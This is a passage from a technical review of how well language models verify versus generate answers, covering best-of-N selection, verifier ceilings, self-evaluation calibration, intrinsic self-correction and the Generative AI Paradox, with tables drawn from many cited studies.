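3. The Base takes in the latents as if they were extra tokens and predicts the words that follow.

In the original design, training updates only the Coprocessor and the placeholders. Coda-Forno and colleagues suspected that the Coprocessor and the Base were communicating poorly. They tested whether the Coprocessor would help more if its activations reached every layer of the Base instead of only the first, or if both networks were trained together so that the Base could learn to use the Coprocessor's output.

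The most important control was a single network with the same number of placeholders, no Coprocessor, and about half as many weights as the pair. It trained on the same text. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two small models, GPT-2 and Qwen-3 (0.6 billion weights). The general score averages five standard tests, and GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems.

| | Single network | Pair, messages to every layer | Pair, trained together |
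|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, general | 48.1 | 46.3 | 48.5 |
| Qwen-3, general | 40.7 | 47.2 | 49.4 |
| GPT-2, GSM8K | 26.5 | 12.0 | 31.5 |
| Qwen-3, GSM8K | 38.5 | 24.0 | 38.6 |

Training the pair together worked best, but in two of the four rows the single network came within half a point of it. In the other two, the pair led by 5 points for GPT-2 on GSM8K and by nearly 9 for Qwen-3 on the general tests. The larger lead is hard to interpret, because further training on ordinary text had lowered Qwen-3's scores on those tests, and the pair also had twice as many weights as the single network. For GPT-2, the researchers also trained a single network about as large as the pair, and it predicted text better than the pair did. That comparison wasn't quite even either, because the Coprocessor started from random weights while the pair's Base was already trained. The researchers didn't train a similar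 control for Qwen-3 because it would have cost too much.

If the Coprocessor had contributed real deliberation, it should have helped most on harder problems. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target (for example, 55 + 36 − 7 − 19 reaches a target of 65). Every system's accuracy fell sharply when the puzzles went from three numbers to five, and the pair's accuracy stayed very close to the single network's. Allowing more than eight latents did not reliably help.

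The latents were also largely redundant. After general training, an average of about 99% of the variation in one latent lay along directions that another latent used. Adding a training penalty for overlap raised accuracy on four-number puzzles with 16 latents from 51.1% to 62.6%, but it made the model worse at predicting ordinary text and didn't reliably help on GSM8K. The puzzle result suggests that a division of labour can be useful, but having two modules wasn't enough to produce one.

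These results are evidence against the idea that slow thinking needs its own module, at least in small models trained this way. We can learn little from them about verifying, because both modules learned to make the next words more predictable and neither had to accept or reject an answer.

### Written self-checks

Reasoning models write things that look like verification, such as "wait, let me check". In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these checks in four models working on competition maths, using GPT-5 to label every step of the written reasoning. Steps that commented on the model's own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. In one model, Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result, and most of the others reconsidered the whole approach. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result.

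A high confirmation rate doesn't show that the checks are poor. If 95 of a model's 100 intermediate results are right, even a perfect checker will confirm 95 of them. The share of wrong results that the checks catch would be a better measure of their quality. The confirmation rate also seems to depend on the sample. When Long and colleagues collected 10,000 rechecks from other competition problems, about 30% had found or corrected an error.

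Suppressing the checks is more informative. Long and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when a model was starting a recheck, then inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. When they did this for every detected recheck, the reasoning became 11–13% shorter and average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

They also tried a selective version, which looked up the 30 most similar past rechecks and intervened only if more than 80% had been unnecessary. This shortened the reasoning by 8–9%. Average accuracy rose by about half a point in two models and fell by 0.9 points in the third. Many of the checks are evidently unnecessary, although as a group they help somewhat.

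Kang and colleagues (2025) had used a cruder method, ending the reasoning as soon as the first candidate answer appeared. Long and colleagues quote figures showing that this shortened the reasoning by 30% and lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. The method removed later changes of approach as well as checks, so the missing checks don't account for all of that loss.

None of this evidence isolates a verifier. The inserted sentence removes a written check, but it also states that the result is right, which may affect what the model writes next. The model could still be evaluating its steps in its activations. Many rechecks also repeat the calculation, so they are partly generation.

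If these checks worked like the interventions in dual-process theories, they should be more common when a problem leaves the model uncertain. Long and colleagues found that the share of steps commenting on the reasoning was highest on MATH500, which has easier problems than the AIME, a demanding school competition. They conclude that such steps don't reliably track difficulty. But Qwen3-8B wrote about 14,600 tokens per problem on the 2024 AIME and 4,900 on MATH500, so it may still have checked itself more times per problem on the AIME.

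### Predictions and labels applied afterwards

The labels "fast" and "slow" are easy to apply after the results are known. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* found that a simple prompt to think step by step could make an ordinary model outperform a reasoning model, and its discussion argues that a dual-process view reconciles the results. That view would have fitted a win for the reasoning model at least as well.

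*Reasoning on a Spectrum* (2025) trained versions of two models to answer in a fast or a slow style. The slow versions did better at arithmetic, and the fast ones did better at commonsense questions. Writing out steps helps with multi-step arithmetic, so the first result doesn't require a theory of two systems. The commonsense result is more surprising, but Evans and Stanovich's theory doesn't imply it, because in their account either type of thinking can give the right answer.

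Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, made a more daring prediction. They had 3,600 AI agents, running on six models, shop in a simulated online grocery store and choose one of two products in each of six categories. For some agents, the store had already selected one of the products. Psychologists regard this nudge as working on automatic, Type 1 processing. For others, the store described one product as having the highest customer satisfaction, a nudge that supposedly works through reflective, Type 2 processing. Halimeh and colleagues predicted that reasoning would weaken the first nudge and strengthen the second. The results bore them out:

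| How often agents chose the favoured product | Reasoning off | Reasoning high |
|---|---|---|
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product with highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

The design balanced the products so that agents would choose the favoured product half the time if the nudge had no effect. The prediction was risky because both percentages would have fallen if reasoning simply made agents harder to influence.

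Still, a simpler account predicts the same pattern. Customer satisfaction is relevant to choosing a product, and the store's preselection isn't. An agent that reasons more may just give more weight to relevant information, and that doesn't require two types of thinking.

The two effects also appeared mainly in different models, which Halimeh and colleagues had not predicted. The averages therefore describe the group better than they describe most individual models. Reasoning reduced Gemini 3.5 Flash's acceptance of preselected products from 84% to 48%. The increase in following satisfaction ratings came mostly from smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini, which went from 91% to 99%. Some larger models had little or no room to increase. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, chose the highest-rated product every time, with or without reasoning.

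Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, also made a testable prediction, which failed for language models. They represented System 1 with networks of words linked by free association, such as "doctor" with "hospital". For System 2, they linked words by dictionary definitions and category relations, such as a neurologist being a kind of doctor. They expected weaker gender stereotypes in the System 2 networks, because the definition of a nurse doesn't include being a woman. To measure stereotypes, they simulated activation spreading along the links from "woman" or "man" and compared how much reached words like "nurse".

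Among the human networks, both kinds of System 2 network had weaker stereotypes on all four topics tested. The networks built from the answers of two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, showed no consistent pattern.

It is hard to say what this failure refutes, because the labels refer to kinds of word data, not ways of thinking. The models produced both associations and definitions by answering prompts, and the experiment didn't compare how much reasoning each took. In the human networks, volunteers supplied the associations, but the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a lexical database that specialists compiled. The weaker stereotypes in WordNet may reflect the conventions of dictionary writing more than slow thinking.

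## Choosing among many sampled answers

In 2021 even the largest language models often failed at school mathematics, because one slip early in a solution spoils every later step. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, proposed letting a model try many times and training a second model to pick the best attempt. They hired freelancers and a data-labelling company to write the GSM8K problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic, and used versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion weights. Their method works like this:

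1. Train GPT-3 on about 7,500 problems with written solutions. The result is the generator.
2. Have the generator write 100 solutions to each of those problems, and label each one right or wrong by its final answer.
3. Copy the generator and train the copy on the labelled solutions, so that it estimates the probability that a solution is correct. The copy is the verifier.
4. Given a new problem, sample 100 solutions and return the one that the verifier scores highest.

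The last step is best-of-N with N = 100, which means sampling 100 answers and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. The small model with a verifier did slightly better than the large model without one, so adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. The verifier didn't help when there were few training problems.

The generator and the verifier began as the same pretrained model. Cobbe and colleagues could have started the verifier from the original GPT-3, but starting from a copy of the generator worked slightly better. They added only two parameters, which shift and scale the score of one spare token, and that score serves as the verdict. They also kept training the verifier to predict text, which made it better at judging answers.

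This shows that training can turn a generator into a verifier with almost no added components. It doesn't show that the generator already contained a verifier, because the copy learned from about 750,000 solutions labelled right or wrong, and the generator had never received those labels.

The verifier may not have been checking the arithmetic very closely either. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the verifier often used "relatively coarse heuristics". The smaller model's accuracy rose up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell. They attribute the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly, which a large enough set of samples will include.

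### Why more samples stop helping

Suppose 20% of a model's solutions are correct, and a verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it accepts 180 of the 200 correct ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 180 of the 260 accepted solutions, or 69%, are correct. If the verifier instead accepts 40% of the wrong ones, it accepts 320 of them, and the share of accepted solutions that are correct falls to 36%.

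Sampling until the verifier accepts something doesn't raise these figures, because the accepted solution is still a random draw from the same mixed pile. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general formula. If a is the share of samples that are both correct and accepted, and s is the share that are accepted at all, the chance of ending up with a correct accepted solution after at most N samples is

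S = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, which leaves a/s as a ceiling. For the two verifiers above, it works out as follows:

| Samples | At least one is correct | Returns a correct one (accepts 10% of wrong) | Returns a correct one (accepts 40% of wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% | 35% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% | 36% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 69% | 36% |

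If the verifier's mistakes were independent, requiring it to accept a solution twice would raise the 69% to 95%. But a verifier that wrongly accepts a solution once tends to accept it again, and *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that a majority vote over repeated checks can even lower the ceiling.

Best-of-N keeps the solution with the top score instead of the first one above a fixed threshold, so taking more samples has the effect of raising the threshold. If the scores of correct and wrong solutions followed bell curves of equal width, the top-scoring solution among enough samples would almost certainly be correct. The decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 samples means that real scores don't follow this pattern, and that on at least some problems the very highest scores must go to wrong solutions.

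Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling for programming tasks. Their verifier was each task's standard unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with the expected one. They then used a much larger set of tests to check which accepted programs really worked. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A program written by a model also cut off everything after the decimal point, but it passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers.

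The same tests were used for every model, but among the programs that passed, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, the programs that passed were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, so no number of extra samples would have let them match GPT-4o's accuracy.

The share of wrong programs among those returned also grew with the number of attempts allowed, even though each attempt is independent of the last. This happens because a model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 87% of programs were correct on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and that the tests let through a quarter of the wrong programs. By the same arithmetic as before, a program that passes the tests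 is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. They also calculated that if returning a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that analysis, even if computing were free.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes the same effect in mathematics. The effect also matters for training, because developers often train models on solutions that a verifier has accepted. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones. If half of all samples for a problem pass, about 1% of the accepted solutions are wrong, but if only 2% pass, about half are wrong. Human experts who regraded accepted solutions found more wrong ones among the problems that had needed more samples. Language models acting as judges underestimated the number of wrong solutions.

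### Checkers outside the model

The ceiling disappears if the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, comes very close. Even if only one in a thousand of a model's proofs is valid, every proof that Lean accepts is valid, so more sampling can only help. Rejecting some valid proofs does little harm, because the model can try again. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* gives the example of Llama 3.1 8B, which can match a version almost nine times its size on two sets of mathematics problems when it has a perfect verifier.

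Results like this depend on somebody having built a reliable, easy-to-run check for the task, so they are not evidence about how the model works inside. A program that typed random symbols would also eventually produce a valid proof, and Lean would accept it, but that would not show that the program contained a verifier. The same applies to test suites and answer keys. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most domains have no such checker, and that a finite set of tests measures only a stand-in for correctness, as the program with the missing decimals illustrates.

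To find out anything about the model itself, researchers have to use the model's own verdicts.

### When a model filters its own answers

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, did this for several families of open models, including Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model judge every answer, and kept those it rated well. Their generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers that survive minus the accuracy of all the answers:

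gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f)

Here f is the generator, g is the verifier (which may be the same model), and J is average accuracy. In the paper's example, a model gives five answers to a question about a babysitter's pay, and three of them are correct (60%). It then accepts three of the five, and two of those are correct (66.7%), so the gap is 6.7 points.

The gap as Song and colleagues define it is smaller than the difference between accuracy at verifying and accuracy at generating. If a generator is right 20% of the time, a verifier that accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones gives the right verdict 90% of the time, which is 70 points above the generator's accuracy. But 69% of the solutions it accepts are correct, so its gap under their definition is 69 − 20 = 49 points. The advantage of this definition is that a verifier scores zero if it ignores the answer,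 however often its verdicts are right.

A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain only one percentage point, so they also calculated a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement. On GSM8K and a harder set of mathematics problems, the relative gap grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining, at least when the models wrote out reasoning before giving a score. The plain gap showed no such trend. The smallest models had no gap with nearly every method of verification, although they solved some of the problems.

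A verifier's effect depended heavily on which model's answers it judged. On GSM8K, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model raised accuracy by 21.6 points when it filtered the half-billion-parameter model's answers, but by only 2.3 points when it filtered its own. When the smaller model filtered the larger one's answers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

The gap was missing on trivia questions and, for all but the largest model, on 4-by-4 sudoku. The four Qwen-2 models got between 6.5% and 41.5% of the trivia questions right, and filtering changed each model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues had predicted this because a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking its answer gives it little new information. On sudoku, the three smaller models gained nothing even though a filled grid is easy to check, while the largest model's accuracy rose from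 8.8% to 25.8%. Song and colleagues suggest that the smaller models can't reason well enough even to check a grid, and that their training data probably contained far more checked mathematics than checked sudoku.

Davidson and colleagues dispute the conclusion about facts. In their experiments with invented facts, a gap appeared reliably, but only over a certain range of exposure to the facts in training. In the basketball example, GPT 5.4 was 34 points better at judging final scores than at producing them.

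The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Davidson and colleagues supplied the false scores themselves, while Song and colleagues had models judge wrong answers that those models had just produced. If a model uses one internal score for both generating and verifying, its own wrong answers are the ones with unusually high scores, so they are the hardest for it to reject. A single score could therefore produce a large gap on an experimenter's wrong answers and almost none on the model's own. This doesn't prove the single-score explanation, since the two teams also used different models and measures.

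### What one score predicts about selection

Selection can help even under the single-score model, because sampling is partly random and doesn't always return the highest-scoring answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to some question in 40% of samples and each of three wrong answers in 20%. A single sample is right 40% of the time, but picking the highest-scoring answer is right every time. On questions where a wrong answer scores highest, picking it is wrong every time. Selection by a single score therefore helps overall as long as the highest-scoring answer is right more often than the average sample, so a positive gap in Song and colleagues' sense is not evidence of a second process.

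The single-score model also predicts that the gain should be roughly the same as the gain from majority voting, which returns the most common answer without using any verdicts. A larger gain would require the language model's own verdicts to pick out correct answers that it seldom gives.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* includes this comparison. Llama 3.3 70B answered questions from four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, 100 times each. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four tests.

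| Method of choosing | Correct |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Llama checks its own answers | 68.2% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% |
| Weaver (33 other models) | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Llama's own checks added nothing, while counting its answers added almost four points. There is no sign here of a separate verifier that could improve on the answers. But the result also counts against a strict single-score model, because verdicts based on the same score should have done about as well as the count. A verdict may be a noisier reading of that score than a count of 100 samples, or the verdicts may depend on something else that doesn't help on these questions.

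Weaver, the system this work introduces, did pick out many correct answers that weren't the most common. It combines 33 verifiers, some of which are chat models told to act as judges and others reward models trained to score answers. A plain average of the ten top-ranked reward models reached only 69.1%, because some of them were poor at these questions. Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers, and it needs labelled answers for only about 1% of the questions to work out which those are. If two verifiers make their mistakes independently, how often they agree depends only on how accurate each is and on how many of the answers are correct. Weaver can therefore estimate every verifier's accuracy by comparing many pairs.

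A committee like this can also succeed without a second kind of process. In signal detection terms, averaging four equally good scores with independent errors doubles d′, the distance between the average scores of correct and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. The real verifiers shared many of their errors on hard questions, so each added verifier helped less than the one before. All 33 are separate models with their own training, so the jump from 68% to 88% is weak evidence about what Llama computes when it answers.

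A model with 400 million weights, trained to imitate Weaver's combined verdicts, kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy. A model that small is unlikely to solve graduate-level science questions itself, so it is probably picking up on cues in the written answers. That would fit Cobbe and colleagues' suspicion that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. A verifier can be very useful for selecting answers without working out whether they are true.

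### What makes a wrong answer hard to catch

A verifier's error rates vary a good deal with the problem and with the model that wrote the answer, although the ceiling calculation treats them as fixed. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, with each model writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it.

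Verifiers accepted correct solutions less often as problems got harder, but there was no consistent change in how often they rejected wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues noticed in individual cases that verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. On a hard problem, the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong, and it then rejects a correct solution for disagreeing. A verifier that works this way generates in order to verify, so its two abilities are unlikely to be independent.

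The generator's strength mainly affected how well verifiers judged wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model. Weak models tended to contradict themselves, whereas strong ones followed an early mistake through consistently. If half of all solutions are correct and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones, accepted solutions are right 74% of the time with Llama's errors but 52% of the time with Qwen3's, barely better than the 50% expected without checking.

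Checking answers can bring a weak generator close to a strong one. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B scored 10.3 points higher than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead shrank to 2.5 points.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at verifying solutions too, though the relation was nearly linear only for problems of medium difficulty. Zhou and colleagues measured verification by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, on which guessing scores 50%. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for the best solvers. We would expect a correlation across models if the same score served both tasks, but also if larger models simply had a better generator and a better verifier.

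Grading only final answers is lenient, since faulty reasoning can end in the right number. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu et al., 2025) tested whether models can check proofs step by step. Three leading models of 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) wrote 200 solutions to recent mathematical olympiad problems, and experts spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in those solutions. They marked 58% of the steps correct, counting a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake.

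Of the 29 verifiers, GPT-5 did best at judging single steps, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. The weakest ones accepted almost everything. Llama 3.3 70B's scores imply that it passed about 98% of correct steps and 90% of wrong ones.

Pandit and colleagues also had the three leading models grade their own solutions. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had got right when writing the solution. They take this as a sign that verifying is easier than solving. But a verifier that accepts every step gets the same score as the solver without checking anything. To score higher, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. The grading rule makes this easier because it also counts steps that depend on a mistake as wrong. If a ten-step proof goes wrong at step four and every later step depends on that one, the model scores 30% as a solver.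 Spotting that one mistake and rejecting every step from there on raises its score as a verifier from 30% to 100%.

So the result shows that these models can catch some of their own mistakes without too many false alarms, which is a useful but more modest finding. The single-score model is consistent with this, because the best step a language model can generate may still score below its threshold for acceptance. There is also little evidence that models are especially bad at catching their own errors. Gemini missed more mistakes in its own proofs than in those of the other two models, but GPT-5 also missed the most in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's mistakes may just have been the hardest to spot.

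A similar scoring problem affects the claim that models improve faster at verifying than at generating. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected 500 unanswered questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and needed a way to screen models' answers to them. They developed their screening methods on 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test written by experts. From weaker to stronger models, accuracy at judging answers rose faster than accuracy at giving them. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged 65% of other models' answers correctly.

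But correct answers to such questions are rare. In the main comparison of screening methods, the published figures imply that only 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so a method that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time. Even the most accurate method compared, which put each answer through three rounds of checks by two models, was right only 85.4% of the time. It was still far more useful than rejecting everything, because 16 of the 40 answers it accepted were correct, which is 40% compared with 13% of the original 500.

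Much of the improvement in accuracy came from the model becoming stricter. With a simple prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 22% of answers correctly. With three rounds of checks, it judged 73% correctly, but the share of correct answers it accepted fell from 91% to 16%. When most answers are wrong, raising the threshold for acceptance will increase accuracy even if the model is no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

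Of the proposed answers to the unsolved questions, 144 passed the screening. Nie and colleagues were able to have people check 91 of these, and 10 were correct.

They also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more of the exam questions correctly than o3, but that o3 judged answers more accurately when given a simple prompt. This reversal may show that answering and judging can vary separately, or it may only reflect a difference in how readily the two models accept answers. Gemini was markedly generous towards answers, especially its own, and because so few answers were correct, generosity alone would lower its accuracy. The two models could therefore be equally good at separating correct answers from wrong ones.

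## Asking a model to judge its own answers

At Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether language models can tell which of their own answers are right. Their models had between 0.8 and 52 billion weights, and the tasks included trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics and programming. The method has three steps:

1. The model answers a question, such as who the first US president was.
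2. A new prompt shows the model the question and its answer, and asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The researchers record the probability that the model gives to "(A)", which they call P(True).

A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it rates at 70% are correct, and so on for other ratings. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples of judged answers made it reasonably well calibrated, but did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the examples mostly corrected the threshold and changed d′ little.

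The models' own answers were also harder for them to judge than answers people had written. This may have little to do with a model judging its own work, because answers from small models were the easiest to judge for models of every size. Larger models probably make subtler mistakes.

Kadavath and colleagues suggest that self-evaluation improves faster than generation as models grow. They found that answers with P(True) above 50% were more accurate than the average answer, by a margin that widened with model size. But that margin can widen without any improvement in judging. If a verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy from 10% to 31% for a weak generator, and from 40% to 73% for a stronger one. The margin grows from 21 points to 33 with the same verifier.

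They also trained the largest model to predict from a trivia question alone whether it would answer correctly. The predictions had an AUC of 0.86, so a model's verdict on its own answer can look well informed just because it reflects how hard the question is.

The finding that models can partly tell their right answers from their wrong ones has held up, as GPT-5's grading of proofs in the previous section suggests. Their calibration is less reliable. As early as 2022, models trained further on human feedback were overconfident until the researchers rescaled their probabilities, and *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports miscalibrated confidence in six frontier models.

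### Self-correction without feedback

A model that can recognise its mistakes might be able to fix them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again using the review, for up to two rounds. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from this procedure, but they used an answer key to stop once the answer was right. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the GSM8K mathematics problems and on a multiple-choice test of common sense.

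| | First answer | After two rounds | With an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

When an answer key keeps the model from revising right answers, accuracy cannot fall. On the common-sense questions, which have five options, replacing GPT-3.5's wrong answers with random guesses among the remaining options, at most twice per question, would bring its accuracy to about 88%. Most of the gain to 89.7% therefore requires no skill at self-correction.

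Huang and colleagues also had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's mathematics. After two rounds and nine responses, 83.0% of the final answers were right. Taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

They conclude that language models can't properly judge their own reasoning. The fall in accuracy doesn't establish that, as a formula in Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, makes clear:

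change in accuracy = (1 − a) × recovery rate − a × harm rate

Here a is the accuracy of the first answers, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. On GSM8K, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small reasoning model from Microsoft, fixed 27 of its 99 wrong answers, a recovery rate of 27%, and made 31 of its 1,220 right answers wrong, a harm rate of 2.5%. The model changed its answers far more selectively than it would have by chance, but its accuracy still fell slightly because it had so few wrong answers to fix.

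Zhang tested 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension, mathematics and causal reasoning. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. The largest gains were over 25 percentage points. For example, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, even though revision made 19% of its correct answers wrong. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) likewise argues that the effect of revision depends on the task.

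Some large gains from self-correction may be due to a poor first prompt. Huang and colleagues re-examined a method for writing text under constraints, where self-correction had raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

The wording of the second prompt matters too. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same set of first answers to reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it the least, while more forceful instructions to switch made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. A prompt that makes a model more likely to change its answer moves a threshold, which is consistent with the single-score model.

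So the blanket claim in Huang and colleagues' title no longer holds. Reasoning models also recheck themselves while they work, and the experiments that suppressed those rechecks found that the rechecks help a little. But asking a model to reconsider a finished answer is still an unreliable way to improve it, and may become less useful as models improve. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* summarises work by Li (2026), who found that weaker models corrected their own errors at a higher rate than stronger ones.

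### The Generative AI Paradox

In the basketball example, GPT 5.4 was much better at verifying scores than at producing them. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that generative models often show the opposite pattern when compared with people: where a model generates as well as a person, it understands less well than that person would.

The study used 13 language datasets covering common sense, dialogue, summarising, reading comprehension and inference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote answers to each task and also chose the right answer from a list. Crowd workers did the same choosing task. To score generating, they also judged whether the models' answers and the datasets' human-written answers were correct. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at generating but lost to them at choosing. On seven of those, both models did.

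The two scores follow different standards. A written answer counts as correct if a worker finds it acceptable, but a chosen answer must match the key. Suppose a model rates four replies in a conversation as almost equally good. It will write an acceptable reply nearly every time but seldom choose the keyed one, so the same ratings could produce both results. People chose the keyed answer more often than models did, so a real difference between them remains.

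GPT-4 picked the right one-sentence summary of a news article every time when the alternatives came from unrelated articles, but only 19% of the time when they contained subtle errors. With four options, guessing would have scored 25%. A person had written the right summary, while GPT-4 had written the three with subtle errors, working from articles in which the researchers had swapped names or other details. The below-chance score suggests that something attracted GPT-4 to the wrong summaries, possibly its own style. If so, the score reflects a bias in judging and doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't detect the errors.

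West and colleagues also asked models questions about text they had just written. GPT-4 wrote a story about friends who spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that the story mentioned only one design. This tests reading comprehension, which is different from verifying an answer. The human baseline was also partly assumed, since no one tested people on stories they had written themselves.

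Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, ran a test closer to verifying. Three models answered 905 trivia questions and then graded other models' answers, including those of Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. The last column, which is not in the paper, is calculated from the accuracy of the graded answers and gives the score a grader would get by calling every answer correct.

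| Model | Own answers right | Verdicts right | Always saying "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 71% |

Oh and colleagues emphasise that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 graded answers less accurately than they answered questions. Google's PaLM-2 seems to be the exception, but its grading accuracy of 70% is no better than marking every answer correct would give. On questions it had answered correctly, it accepted 84% of other models' wrong answers. GPT-3.5 graded less accurately than if it had marked every answer correct, and only GPT-4 clearly used the answers it was shown when grading.

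Much of the reversal also comes from Vicuna, which often added new questions after its answer. GPT-4's verdicts on the other two models' answers were right 87–88% of the time, the same rate at which its own answers were right. The sign of GPT-4's gap therefore depended on whose answers it graded.

Even on questions it had answered correctly, GPT-4 rejected 21% of other models' right answers and accepted 20% of their wrong ones. Under the single-score model, GPT-4 gave the right answer the highest score on each of these questions, so a badly placed threshold could make it reject the right answer or accept a wrong one, but not both on the same question. Separate totals for the two errors can't show whether GPT-4 ever made both on the same question.

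### Task demands

Psychologists have long known that a child may fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, infants look towards a named object months before they can say its name. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) applies this idea to models. One puzzle, a version of the bat-and-ball problem, gives the total price of a chair and a coat as $13 and says the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In the harder format, the model writes the price of the coat. The easier format compares the probabilities the model gives to the correct answer, $1.50, and the tempting wrong answer, $3.

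Models did better in the easier format, and the difference was greatest for small models and those with less training. Both formats use the same probabilities. A model may give a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3 and still write a third answer, because neither is very likely. The same score can therefore clearly produce a gap between the formats, though the model never gives a verdict in the easier one.

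Hu and Frank suggest that the reversed gap in the Generative AI Paradox may come from the deliberately difficult wrong answers. The drop from 100% to 19% supports this, since only the alternatives changed, not the model or the task. Format still affects results in newer models. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* compared forced choice with open answers on identical material in 2026 and found that forced choice overstated what models could do in open answers.

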